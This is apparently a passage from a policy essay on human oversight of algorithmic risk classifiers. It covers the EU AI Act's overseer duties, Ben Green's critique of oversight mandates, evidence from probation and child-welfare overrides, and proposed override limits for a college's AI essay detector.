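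Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act provides for both overriding individual decisions and suspending the system, but it doesn't specify how an overseer can tell when an override would improve a decision.

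Who must prove that a classifier works also depends heavily on which groups the developer says it is for. If a vendor states that its essay detector is not intended for second-language writers, a college that uses it on them anyway cannot rely on the vendor's accuracy figures. The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers systems that evaluate learning or detect cheating during tests, but it's less clear whether it covers a detector used on ordinary coursework.

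The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Whether oversight rules ask too much of people

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two main flaws. They assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the evidence suggests that people do this badly. They also give agencies a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and then blame front-line workers for the results. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its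 proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

The records of probation officers and bail judges largely support Green's first point. But the Allegheny call workers compensated for many scores that were too low, which a ban on overrides would have prevented. Reviewers also need a way to correct a false input like the one in Glenn Rodríguez's assessment. So there is a good case for keeping the power to override even where people use it badly on average.

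Green could accept most of this reply, because he objects mainly to agencies that treat oversight as a reason to trust an algorithm. But his proposal has the same problem as suspension, because an agency that can't meet his standard still has to make its decisions, and it may have no better evidence about how well its staff would make them without the algorithm.

### Rules for overriding

US federal probation officers' discretionary overrides made predictions worse even though the officers had to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval. The overrides might have been even worse without these rules, but there was no comparison group to test this. The written reasons did let researchers see how often officers had repeated factors already in the score. An agency could catch this earlier with a form on which officers must state a fact the classifier lacks and how someone else could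 verify it.

Requiring approval for a decision discourages people from making it. This may have happened in Allegheny, where call workers needed approval to decline an investigation. A college mainly worried about false accusations should therefore require a second teacher's agreement to accuse a student, but not to clear one. The second teacher should read the essay before hearing what the first one thinks.

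Some experimental evidence supports limiting the size of overrides. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test results and let them choose whether to use an imperfect model. People were more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast more accurately as a result.

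The federal data suggest that such a limit might be as small as one point on the PCRA's scale. The people officers singled out were riskier than others at their level, but by no more than about a third of the difference in risk between adjacent categories. Since the middle categories are three or four points wide, that extra risk was worth about one point at most. An agency could let officers add or subtract one point and then apply the usual thresholds, so that only people close to a threshold would change category.

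Such a tight limit makes sense only if the classifier is roughly right. At the college with plainer writers, where most flags are wrong, the limit would stop a good teacher from correcting them. For an untested population, limits should be looser and records more thorough. The records should cover the essays on which the teacher and the classifier agree as well as the overrides.

The college also needs a rule for when repeated overrides in individual cases should lead it to decide whether to suspend the classifier. For example, if teachers clear ten flagged essays in a term because the students write in a second language, the rule could require the dean to decide within two weeks whether to keep using the classifier for those students. Ten is an arbitrary number, but without some such rule, a student's chance of being accused could depend on which teacher read the essay.
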